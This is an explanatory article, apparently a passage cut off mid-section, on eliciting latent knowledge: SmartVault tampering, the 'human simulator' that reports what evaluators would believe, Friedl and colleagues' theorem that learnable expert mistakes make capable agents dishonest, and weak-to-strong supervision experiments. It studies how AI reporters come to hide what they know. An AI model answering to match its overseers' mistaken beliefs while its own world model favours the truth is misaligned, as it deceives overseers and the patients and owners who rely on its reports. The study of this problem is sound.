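# Eliciting latent knowledge when a model learns to imitate biased experts

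## The problem: reporting what is true or what experts would say

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. It arises when a model has learned more about some part of the world than the people who train and question it. A fact is latent if the person asking cannot observe it directly, such as whether a patient has a disease. Developers want the model to answer questions about latent facts from its world model, the internal representation of how things are that it uses to predict what happens. But people supply the answers that the model trains on, and it can match those answers just as well by predicting what people would say.

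Suppose a hospital trains a neural network on chest scans and records of what later happened to each patient, until the network can forecast from a new scan how the patient will fare. The hospital then wants answers in words, so it trains the network further on examples that pair a scan and the question "Is there a tumour?" with the answer radiologists gave. These radiologists regularly overlook small tumours behind the collarbone. The network's forecasts do account for those tumours, because the records show that patients who had them fell ill.

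The hospital could end up with a network that answers "yes" when its world model contains a tumour, or one that answers "yes" when radiologists would have written "yes". On most scans, nobody could tell which one the hospital has. On a scan with a small tumour behind the collarbone, the imitating network answers "no" but correctly predicts that the patient will get worse. If the training set includes such scans with the radiologists' mistaken readings, the imitating network scores better.

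*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways one party can know more than another, as the network may know more than the radiologists. One party may observe more than the other. Astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. Or both parties may observe the same things and one may draw better conclusions. A drone can stream its laser range readings to a human operator who sees every point but can't interpret them, while the drone's software estimates the size and distance of each object. The radiology network is like the drone because it sees the same scan as the radiologists but may infer more from it.

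### The SmartVault

The standard thought experiment comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the founding report on the problem, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The building has a camera and many actuators, which can work together in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

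The main component of that system is the predictor, a model trained to forecast observations. Given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge how good each outcome seems, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted video scores best.

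People can follow some action sequences, but many are far too complicated, so people must judge them entirely by the video. Replacing the diamond with a convincing fake produces a video that looks good, and so does tampering with the camera. In the retelling of the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and takes the real one. The human raters see a diamond and approve, which trains the system towards helping thieves fool the camera. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the search procedure selects for videos that look good, even when they are false.

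The predictor, however, must correctly forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has left with it. The diamond no longer explains the picture, so the predictor must somehow represent the photograph, the fake or the hacked camera, which means it represents tampering that the viewer cannot see. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they decline to rely on it because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat any fixed set of sensors. They also regard an arms race between the owner and the owner's own security system as dangerous.

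The developers instead add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in human terms, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train it is on situations that people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, and people can label the results confidently because any tampering is crude enough for everyone to notice. The developers then hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI produces plans that nobody can follow.

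### Two ways to compute an answer

To see what such a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. In a tiny net for the vault, "diamond in the room" and "camera hacked" would both have arrows to "video shows a diamond". Each node carries a rule that gives the probability of its values once the nodes pointing to it (its parents) have theirs, and multiplying these rules together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

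P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Running such a net forwards is easy, since it only requires drawing a value for each node in turn, starting at the top. Reasoning backwards from an observation to its causes is much harder, because it requires weighing every possible explanation for it. For simplicity, one can imagine the model listing every possible world and computing its probability, though a real system would have to approximate.

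The predictor's net has nodes for the first part of the video, the actions, and the second part of the video. Other nodes, between these, represent the world at every level of detail, from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire. To make a prediction, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions at their known values, computes the joint probability of everything else, and reads off the second part of the video. If it predicts a diamond on screen because a robber will hack the camera, the hacking must appear somewhere in that joint distribution.

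The human labeller has a different, smaller net. The labeller watches both parts of the video, looks at the actions, infers probabilities for the net's nodes, and uses the relevant nodes to answer a question.

A direct translator is a reporter that works from the predictor's conclusions. It takes the predictor's distribution over all its nodes and applies a function that turns them into values for the human's nodes. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's whereabouts, with the options "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space recording what is there. The function goes through the points, finds the diamond, and checks which human option covers that location. The reporter then answers from the human node, just as the labeller would, except that the value in the node came from the predictor.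 (Such functions may be very hard to find if the predictor's concepts do not line up with human ones.)

A human simulator takes much less from the predictor than a direct translator does. It runs a copy of the human's inference procedure on the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part, then reports the result. According to Christiano and colleagues, the human simulator fills the human's nodes with what the human would believe after seeing that video and those actions, whereas the direct translator fills them with what the human should believe.

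An appendix to their report gives a numerical example of how far the two answers can differ. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault intervenes. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in memory. The predictor has learned that these accesses can corrupt neighbouring memory and produce a false camera picture, so for such sequences it puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance that the vault actually stops the robber at 1%. People can see the memory accesses but attach no meaning to them, and put both chances at 1%. Suppose the video then shows a diamond. In the predictor's net, tampering is by far the likelier explanation, and Bayes' rule puts the probability that the diamond is really there at about 2% (0.01 divided by 0.495). In the human net, the two explanations are equally likely, and the same rule gives about 50%. The direct translator would therefore report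 2% and the human simulator 50%, even though both use the same predictor.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on its contest for solutions, gives a simpler version of the contrast. Two worlds produce an identical video of a diamond on a pedestal, but the diamond is there in only one of them. Asked whether the diamond is there, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds because its answer depends only on the observations. The direct translator answers "yes" in the world with the diamond and "no" in the other.

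For readers who find vaults and diamonds too loose, Christiano and colleagues restate everything in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead by fixed rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. People in this world never see a cell. They see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, for instance one of size five that moves diagonally. The predictor has discovered the cells and keeps a probability P(w) for every complete history w of the grid that fits the observations. Asked how likely it is that a given object is at a given place and time, the two reporters compute:

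- Direct translator: the sum over all w of P(w) × (1 if the object's pattern of cells is there in w, otherwise 0)
- Human simulator: the sum over all w of P(w) × (the probability a human would give to the object being there, after seeing the block counts that w produces)

Both sums run over the same histories with the same weights. In the human simulator's sum, though, each history affects the answer only through the block counts, so details the counts leave out make no difference.

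Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. They argue that some networks might reason this way about some things, so a trustworthy training method should handle that case, and that messier internals seem unlikely to make an honest reporter easier to get. This is a reasonable basis for using the case to rule out training methods, but they do not estimate how often a real network would become a human simulator.

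### Truthful, honest and imitative answers

The difference between being truthful and being honest matters in this setting. In *Truthful and honest AI*, Evans calls a system truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat can be honest in saying so. If it says the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes, it can be truthful without being honest.

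Friedl and colleagues turn these ideas into formal definitions. Let Y be the fact in question and y the answer.

- The answer is truthful if Y = y in the actual world.
- It is honest if no other value of Y has a higher probability under the model's own world model, given what the model observes.
- It is imitative if y is the evaluator's best guess about Y, given what the evaluator observes.

They call a system that always gives the imitative answer an evaluation simulator. The term is broader than ARC's "human simulator" because the evaluator may also be a committee or another program. For simplicity, they assume the evaluator has a correct world model and so makes mistakes only when it lacks information, though they concede in a footnote that this is too optimistic. The radiologists' case requires an analysis without that assumption, because they have all the information in the scan and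 misread it.

Three scans show how the definitions sort answers. In each, the network answers "no tumour".

| Case | What is so | The network's world model favours | Radiologists would say | Truthful | Honest | Imitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Tumour | No tumour | Tumour | No | Yes | No |
| Consensus that happens to be right | No tumour | No tumour | No tumour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
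| Known error, repeated | Tumour | Tumour | No tumour | No | No | Yes |

The honest mistake is a failure of knowledge, in which the network takes a tumour for scar tissue. Better data or a larger model might fix it, but ELK does not require that. Friedl and colleagues point out that a model can always answer honestly but may not be able to answer truthfully, because it may not know everything about its environment.

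When the consensus is right, the answer passes every test, whether the network used its world model or a model of radiologists. One correct answer therefore gives very little evidence about which kind of reporter produced it. For this reason, the formal definitions apply honesty to policies and agents as well as to single answers. A policy, the rule by which a system picks its answers, is honest only if every answer it gives is honest. An agent is honest only if its policy stays honest under every shift in the kind of case it meets, so a human simulator that gives honest answers on 99 scans in 100 is still not an honest agent.

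ELK is about the case where a model repeats the experts' error, and the sources disagree on whether such a model is truthful. Evans allows that a system that repeats a false expert consensus might still count as truthful, because even the best human experts sometimes make false statements. That may be a fair standard for consumer products. Under the definitions of Friedl and colleagues, the answer is untruthful. Their usage is better here, because the lenient one would excuse a network that has better information than the experts and does not report it.

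Friedl and colleagues prove that, in environments where an agent can guess Y correctly, its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones above some level of capability. Above that level, rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones. But developers can only reward what they can check, and the facts at issue are latent for them.

### When a model counts as knowing better

The table relies on the assumption that we can say what a network's world model favours. Evans gives an example that makes this look less simple. Suppose GPT-3, an early large language model, can accurately predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to some question and that a layperson would answer "no". Does GPT-3 know that the answer is "yes"?

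Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and do not expect one until someone has solved the problem, so they use an informal test with three parts. First, the model has to understand the question. Being able to predict how people would answer nearly any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms is enough. Second, its answer has to be unambiguously wrong, which usually means wrong about something concrete. Third, it has to know that the answer is wrong, which is most likely when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. A SmartVault meets all three conditions if it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because it is about to install a convincing fake, and then reports that the real diamond is still in place.

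Their appendix describes the last part in more detail. The fact must have observable effects that people roughly understand. It must also matter to the model's training objective, so that the best output would have been different if the fact had been different. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact, and this tracking should be the reason the model does well. Finally, on the input where the reporter goes wrong, the feature must make the model's other outputs better than they would be if the reporter's answer were true.

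These conditions explain why the hospital's network had to learn from patients' later records as well as from readings. Its forecast for the patient with the hidden tumour is accurate because something inside it tracks such tumours. Tracking them would not have helped a network trained only on the radiologists' readings, since a tumour that every radiologist overlooks does not affect the labels. That network might answer "no" on the same scan and have no knowledge of the tumour to elicit.

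Christiano and colleagues use this notion of knowledge to define the task fairly precisely. Given any model, its training objective and its training procedure, a solution must produce a modified model that can also answer questions in natural language. The modified model must need a similar amount of computation to train and run, and do about as well on the original objective. When it answers a question, there must be no alternative answer that it unambiguously knows to be better. What counts as "unambiguously" is left to human judgment, which Christiano and colleagues call unsatisfying but argue is harmless for now, because the failures they have found so far are blatant.

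They also restrict the questions. Their "narrow elicitation" covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking and that have a clear answer for anyone who understood the situation. For example, an AI might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting chairs. Asked whether a chair is the one that stood there a minute ago, it should still say "yes", unless somebody has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, in which case "yes" is plainly wrong. Narrow elicitation excludes questions that rest on a badly flawed concept. If overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes influenza, they might ask an AI that understands viruses whether there was miasma at a party. The concept is too poor to support a clear right answer, so a strange reply would not count against the AI. Friedl and colleagues also leave such cases out of their formal account,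 which assumes that the model and its developers share one set of variables. They wonder what an honest answer could be when a question matches nothing in the model's picture of the world.

A narrow reporter doesn't have to flag manipulation that works through mechanisms people have no concept for, such as an advertisement selected to shift a viewer's values years later. Christiano and colleagues still think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough for safety. They hope that if people can reliably learn whether they are alive, unharmed and looking at real camera footage, they can put off the harder questions until they are wiser. Even if that hope is wrong, asking only for narrow answers makes the problem easier to argue about, because nobody disputes what the right answer about the diamond is.

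### Where the problem came from

Before the problem had its current name, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the best way to fit human labels is to model the human who produces them. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an essay that Christiano and colleagues credit to Yudkowsky, describes an AI learning the concept of a strawberry. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and a second person presses a button on seeing what looks like a strawberry. The button press is the end of a causal chain that runs from the strawberry through the second person's eyes, judgment and finger, and a concept taken from late in the chain fits the labels better than one taken from early in it. If the second person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, the label can be explained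 by a theory of what makes the button go down but not by any theory of strawberries. A sufficiently capable learner would therefore settle on the concept "whatever gets the button pressed", which a realistic plastic strawberry would satisfy.

Paul Christiano took up the question in a series of posts in 2021, in terms closer to present-day machine learning. In *a problem and three ideas*, a model watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. The intended model combines a world model with a translation from it into natural language. If it predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, it reports this when asked. Christiano's instrumental model has a similar world model but uses it to predict the answers that the people who produced the training data would give. If the blackmailer has deceived those people,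 its answers conceal the blackmail. The two models are also called the intended policy and the instrumental policy. The latter is instrumental because it answers questions well only as a means to a low training loss.

One commenter objected that Christiano had no way to tell "real" answers from others, and that people ultimately decide what counts as real. The commenter suggested that "No one entered the data center" might be a fair answer if the only visitor had permission to be there. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly. But everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or manipulated, so imitating them is different from answering well. In the cases that worried Christiano, the visitor had erased the surveillance logs. The December report restricts itself to plain questions for the same purpose.

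That report changed the emphasis. Christiano's post had focused on a model that must predict people anyway and can use that predictor to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues dropped this assumption because a reporter might learn to simulate the labeller from scratch, which they thought was the harder and more general case. They also focused less than Yudkowsky on mistakes in the labels and more on which reporter training would find if the labels were perfect. They considered the underlying problem the same, and wrote that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute deserved significant credit for having worked on it long before. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

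*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under several standards of oversight at once, still uses the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" to explain ELK.

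## Why systematic errors in expert labels reward imitation

Training compares a model's answers with the labels and has no other access to the truth. Wherever a label is wrong, a reporter scores better by repeating the mistake than by correcting it. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the labeller ever makes a mistake, training will prefer the human simulator, which copies it. The argument has four premises:

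- Some of the experts' labels are wrong.
- Something about the case predicts which labels are wrong.
- The model can learn to make that prediction.
- Training rewards agreement with the labels, whether or not they are true.

If all four hold, a model can lower its loss by learning where the experts go wrong and giving their wrong answers there.

The second premise holds only for systematic errors, which can be predicted from details of the case. For example, radiologists might regularly overlook small tumours behind the collarbone. If a radiologist knows the right answer but clicks the wrong box, the error is random, because nothing in the case predicts it.

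Whether an error is predictable also depends on the model's inputs and what it can learn from them. If radiologists make more mistakes at the end of a long shift, a network given only scans can't predict those mistakes, but one also given the time of each reading can. A more capable model, or one with richer inputs, may therefore predict errors that look like noise to a weaker model. A wrong label doesn't reward imitation over honesty if the tumour leaves no trace that the network could detect, because an honest reporter will also answer "no tumour" and match the label.

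### A worked example with 1,000 scans

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled scans. Fifty show an atypical form of a disease, and every expert labels them healthy. The experts label the other 950 correctly. A human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a truthful reporter matches 950.

The usual training loss for this kind of task is cross-entropy, which for each scan is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the label, measured in nats. If each reporter assigns 99% probability to its own answer, a label that matches that answer adds about 0.01 nats to the reporter's loss, and one that doesn't adds about 4.6 nats.

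- Human simulator: 1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 10 nats
- Truthful reporter: 950 × 0.01 + 50 × 4.6 ≈ 240 nats

The truthful reporter's loss is about 230 nats (331 bits) higher than the human simulator's. Lowering its confidence to 95% on every answer would reduce its loss to about 199 nats, which is still far above the human simulator's 10.

Training might still favour the truthful reporter if it is simpler. One idealised way to weigh fit against simplicity is to add each reporter's loss in bits to the length in bits of its shortest description. Imitation then has the lower total unless describing the experts' bias takes more than 331 bits. That is about 41 characters of text at eight bits each, enough for "if the pattern is atypical, say healthy". A neural network doesn't store its rules as text, so the comparison is only a rough guide. But a network that already recognises the atypical pattern may need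 to learn very little more to call it healthy.

More data of the same kind makes things worse. Each additional wrong label adds about 6.6 bits to the truthful reporter's disadvantage, while the description of the bias stays the same length. Even a bias that took 10,000 bits to describe would be worth learning after about 1,500 wrong labels, which at the same error rate means 30,000 scans. (A developer could make the penalty for complexity grow with the dataset, but that would also discourage the network from learning real medical detail.)

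Now suppose that the experts recognise the atypical disease, but a clerical fault flips 50 labels at random. The scans don't show which labels were flipped, so the most likely label for each scan is still the true one. The human simulator and the truthful reporter therefore give the same answer on every scan.

| Reporter, 99% confident | Loss when experts miss 50 atypical cases | Loss when 50 labels flip at random |
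|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 10 nats | 240 nats |
| Truthful reporter | 240 nats | 240 nats |

A network could beat both reporters on the randomly flipped labels only by memorising them. Specifying which 50 of 1,000 scans have flipped labels takes about 282 bits. Memorising them saves only about 272 bits compared with a truthful reporter that lowers its confidence to 95% to allow for the noise, so it isn't worthwhile. It also doesn't help with new scans.

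Many real biases fall between these two cases. Suppose the experts catch the atypical disease in 35 of the 50 scans and miss it in 15, with no pattern to which ones they miss. "Disease" is still their most likely label, so the imitative answer is also the true one. But the imitator would assign it only 70% probability. Its loss on those scans would be about 31 nats, compared with 69 for a truthful reporter that assigns it 99%. Training would therefore make the model less confident about the disease without changing its answer.

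### Biased labels in practice

Radiologists' grades of knee X-rays are a documented case of expert labels that leave something out. The grades rate the severity of osteoarthritis on a standard scale. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade, which had suggested that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' own reports of pain from their X-rays (*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, 2021). The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9% for the radiologists' grades.

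The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the radiologists' grades missed, and the omission affected some groups of patients more than others. A network trained only on the grades would have been rewarded for the same omission. This case differs from the scan example because pain is not the same thing as joint damage, and the radiologists may have applied their scale correctly. It still supports the second premise, because Pierson and colleagues used labels from patients to train a network that found information in the X-rays that the grades left out.

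Language models learn human errors from ordinary text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The paper introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, as one would expect if they were better at predicting what people write, including their errors. The scores were low partly because Lin and colleagues had selected many questions that GPT-3 got wrong.

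In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before training on human feedback, and much better after it. TruthfulQA is now a poor guide to the newest models, because its questions and reference answers have been public since 2021 and a model may have seen them. It also tests misconceptions that well-informed people can correct, so a high score is little evidence about whether a model avoids mistakes that experts share.

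### The argument as a theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove a version of the argument using causal influence diagrams, which add two kinds of node to the Bayes nets from the previous section. A decision node represents the agent's choice, and the arrows into it show what the agent observes before choosing. A utility node represents the training reward.

In the running example, an AI receives weather reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it, but nobody measures it directly. Developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility.

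Their diagram for the theorem adds a node, E, for the evaluator's view of the correct answer. The agent's answer is D, and the utility is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. In the hospital example, arrows would run from the disease to the scan, from the scan to both the radiologists' reading (E) and the network's answer (D), and from E and D to the utility.

An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under every relevant change in circumstances. Suppose the wind gauge at the weather station jams and always shows "no wind", but the reward depends on readings from another station. A robustly capable agent would stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from its other measurements.

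Friedl and colleagues define an evaluator's mistakes as learnable if, for some question about a fact Y and some training distribution, the following two best guesses differ:

- the value of E with the highest probability, given what the agent observes
- the value of Y with the highest probability, given what the agent observes

The 50 atypical scans meet this definition because the most likely reading is "healthy" and the most likely truth is "disease". The 50 random flips don't meet it, and neither does the case where experts miss 15 of the 50, because in both cases the most likely reading matches the most likely truth. The definition covers only the single most likely answer, so it leaves out the shift in confidence that cross-entropy would reward.

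Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. The proof is short. On a question where the two guesses differ, expected utility is highest for the answer that the evaluator probably believes. A robustly capable agent gives that answer. But such an agent also has an accurate world model, which favours the true answer, so the agent is not reporting what it believes. (A companion result, Theorem 5.2, shows that flawless labels would not guarantee honesty either.)

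The theorem holds without the simplifying assumption that the evaluator errs only because of missing information. The proof uses only the fact that utility depends on agreement with E, so it also applies when E comes from a shared misreading.

The claim that the agent knows better needs more support. It relies on an earlier theorem in the paper, which assumes that the agent's observations determine the true answer. Theorem 5.1 does not restate this condition, and many scans leave it uncertain whether a patient is ill. The gap looks fixable because an accurate world model would still favour the truth whenever one value is clearly the most probable.

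A more serious limitation is that the theory supports inferring that an agent's world model is accurate only if the agent behaves almost optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment. Doing well on the training scans is a much weaker condition, and a network trained only on radiologists' readings could meet it and still have no better knowledge to report, as the previous section explained. The theorem also assumes that answers affect the reward only directly, not by changing anything else the reward depends on. That assumption fails if the hospital treats patients based on the network's answers and later uses their outcomes to evaluate the network.

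"Learnable" and "optimal" are idealisations too. A mistake counts as learnable if the true probabilities make it predictable, no matter how many examples or how large a network it would take to learn the pattern. The theorem's optimal agent has no preference for simple rules, never stops training early and has unlimited data. Real training has all of these limits, so whether a network copies the experts' errors is partly an empirical question.

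### Experiments with flawed supervisors

The best-known experiments on that question come from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI. They replaced the fallible human expert with a small language model. They fine-tuned this model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for some task and then used it to label new examples. A larger model, the strong student, trained on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. They then calculated how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student had closed:

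performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 90%, a student that scored 75% would recover half the gap between them, and one that scored 60% would recover none of it.

The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40% when student and supervisor were close in size but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst, with recovery usually about 10%, for reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several chatbot replies people prefer.

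One possible explanation is that the language models had already seen much of the relevant material in human text, so the weak labels only had to elicit it. Burns and colleagues tested this with image models that had learned without any labels. They trained a simple classifier on top of the stronger image model, using labels from an older network that was 56.6% accurate. The classifier reached 64.2%, and correct labels would have taken it to 74.9%. It therefore recovered about 42% of the gap between the older network's accuracy and what correct labels would have achieved, so earlier exposure to human answers can't be the whole explanation.

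These results show that training on systematically flawed labels doesn't always end in pure imitation, but the students did copy some of the errors. Their rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if they agreed on some wrong answers. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points over its value at the end of training. Developers couldn't do this in practice, because finding the best moment requires correct labels.

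Burns and colleagues expected unlimited training data to produce perfect imitation and no recovery, in line with the theorem, but their students trained briefly on limited data. They found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. This is the opposite of the trend in *TruthfulQA*, where larger models repeated more human misconceptions. A plausible reason is that language models train mostly on predicting text by people and almost never on predicting the mistakes of one particular small model.

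An appendix to the paper tests the role of predictability directly. It uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer off a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The supervisor's probe could use only some of the activations for a set of science questions, while the student's could use all of them, so the student was able to reproduce the supervisor exactly. Burns and colleagues compared three sets of labels:

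- With the supervisor's own labels, the student barely improved on the supervisor and copied many of its errors.
- With correct labels flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- With random flips added to the supervisor's labels, the student recovered to about the supervisor's own level.

The mixed-error result is the most relevant to biased experts. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it recovered the supervisor's opinion.

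In another test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question stating what the supervisor thought, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by copying it. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With an extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, recovery was about 5%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks. They acknowledge that their main results may therefore be too optimistic about future models, which will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

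### Which errors a student keeps

Later theory explains these mixed results by asking which of the supervisor's errors the student is able to fit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the central inequality from this line of work:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that is small in favourable conditions. A student that fits its labels perfectly has no misfit, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that it will improve on the supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes related work in which students surpass their supervisors when they can't fit the supervisors' mistakes.

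*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three reasons from earlier studies why a student may fail to fit its supervisor's mistakes: the student can represent more than the supervisor, its training penalises complexity more heavily, or training stops before it has absorbed the errors. The paper adds the number of labelled examples as another factor. Of these, only greater capacity comes with a stronger model, and it helps only if the student uses it for the task and not for modelling the supervisor.

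Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact result for a simple case. Their student finds the closest match to the supervisor's labels that it can represent, using a fixed set of features. Its mean squared error is then the sum of two parts:

student's error = (part of the truth it can't represent) + (part of the supervisor's error it can represent)

The student filters out supervisor errors that lie outside its features and keeps the rest in full. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the student can represent the direction of the supervisors' largest errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for another linear model. The student inherits the teacher's error one-to-one within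 the part of the problem it learns and suppresses the teacher's noise elsewhere.

These results are for linear students, and large neural networks may behave differently, but they suggest why success with weak supervisors might not carry over to human experts. A network that can recognise the atypical disease can also represent the rule "call it healthy", so it can learn the experts' bias. As a model gets better at representing human judgment, it can fit more human errors, so its limitations will filter out fewer of them.

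Asking more experts helps with errors they make independently, but not with a bias they all share. Suppose each expert's estimate of some quantity is the sum of the truth, a shared bias and an individual error. Subtracting one estimate from another cancels the truth and the shared bias, leaving only the difference between the individual errors. A hospital could therefore measure every disagreement among its radiologists and learn nothing about what they all miss. Li and Cai prove a general version of this and construct two worlds that look identical without correct labels. The supervisors make the same predictions in both worlds, but a student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other.

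A weighted average of the experts has the same limitation, because a bias they all share passes through unchanged when the weights add up to one. This matters for methods such as the one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), which learns how much weight to give each supervisor. The paper found that ordinary students often did worse than their weak supervisors when the test data differed from the training data. Its method improves on alternatives by more than 30% on such data, partly by giving more weight to the more accurate supervisors, but this would not remove an error that all of them make.

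*Trust Functions*, a 2026 paper on choosing which weak labels to use, reports a persistent gap between students trained by weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels. It attributes part of that gap to the supervisors' systematic mistakes, which students inherit unless the structure of the data lets them correct the errors.

### Repairing the labels

Christiano and colleagues accept that an honest reporter needs, in some sense, labels with no systematic errors, but they consider data quality a more tractable problem than choosing between reporters that fit perfect labels equally well. If a training method favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect, it should still do so when few enough are wrong. By the accounting used for the 1,000 scans, the method would still favour a truthful reporter with about 150 wrong labels if that reporter's description were 1,000 bits shorter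 than the human simulator's. An appendix to their report suggests four ways to stay within such a margin, though a bias shared by every expert is a hard test for all four.

The developers can stop rewarding exact agreement with a label and penalise the model only when people judge its answer unambiguously worse than a generated alternative. This removes the reward for copying arbitrary choices, such as how an expert words a report or decides a borderline case. But the experts in the scan example are sure that the atypical cases are healthy, so they would judge "disease" unambiguously worse than "healthy" and penalise the truthful reporter on all 50 scans.

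A reporter that learns from fewer examples could tolerate a higher error rate. Christiano and colleagues reason that if it needs only 10,000 examples, it can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. This would help with rare mistakes, but 5% of the hospital's labels are wrong, so 10,000 examples would contain about 500 errors. If the reporter learns quickly by reusing parts of the predictor, it may also reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour and so become a human simulator more easily. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that the hardest cases will need a lot of data, because the honest reporter is relatively complex in those cases.

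Christiano and colleagues think realistic care might produce a dataset of a billion examples without a single error, though applying such care to every label could be too expensive. They suggest looking for the few examples that tip training towards the human simulator. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour, could help find these examples. Developers could then relabel or discard them.

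When radiologists share a bias, the wrong labels may not look like outliers, because all 50 follow the same rule. If the hospital found them and asked for new readings, other radiologists would give the same answers. Discarding the wrong labels would remove the reward for imitation, but to identify them reliably, the developers would need some situations in which they could already tell an honest reporter from a human simulator.

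The developers can train another AI as a critic that points out how an expert's answer might be wrong. The critic only needs to make the expert unsure enough to withhold judgment, which removes the wrong label from training. Christiano and colleagues expect this task to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict outcomes, human judgments and the truth, since it would have a good model of how people make inferences.

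This is the most promising of the four remedies against a shared bias, because a critic can bring in evidence that the experts didn't use. It could point out that patients with the atypical pattern tended to become ill later. But the developers must also train the critic, and if they reward only caveats that experts find convincing, biased experts may reject the right ones. A radiologist who believes the pattern is harmless might dismiss a comment about the pattern itself, but find it harder to dismiss the records of fifty patients who had it and later fell ill.

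## Why correct labels alone do not rule out imitation

Suppose the hospital finds the 50 scans that its experts misread and removes them from the training set. The remaining 950 labels are all correct, so training no longer penalizes a truthful reporter for disagreeing with the experts. But the human simulator also matches all 950 labels, and at 99% confidence each reporter has a total loss of about 10 nats. Their answers differ only when a new patient has the atypical form of the disease.

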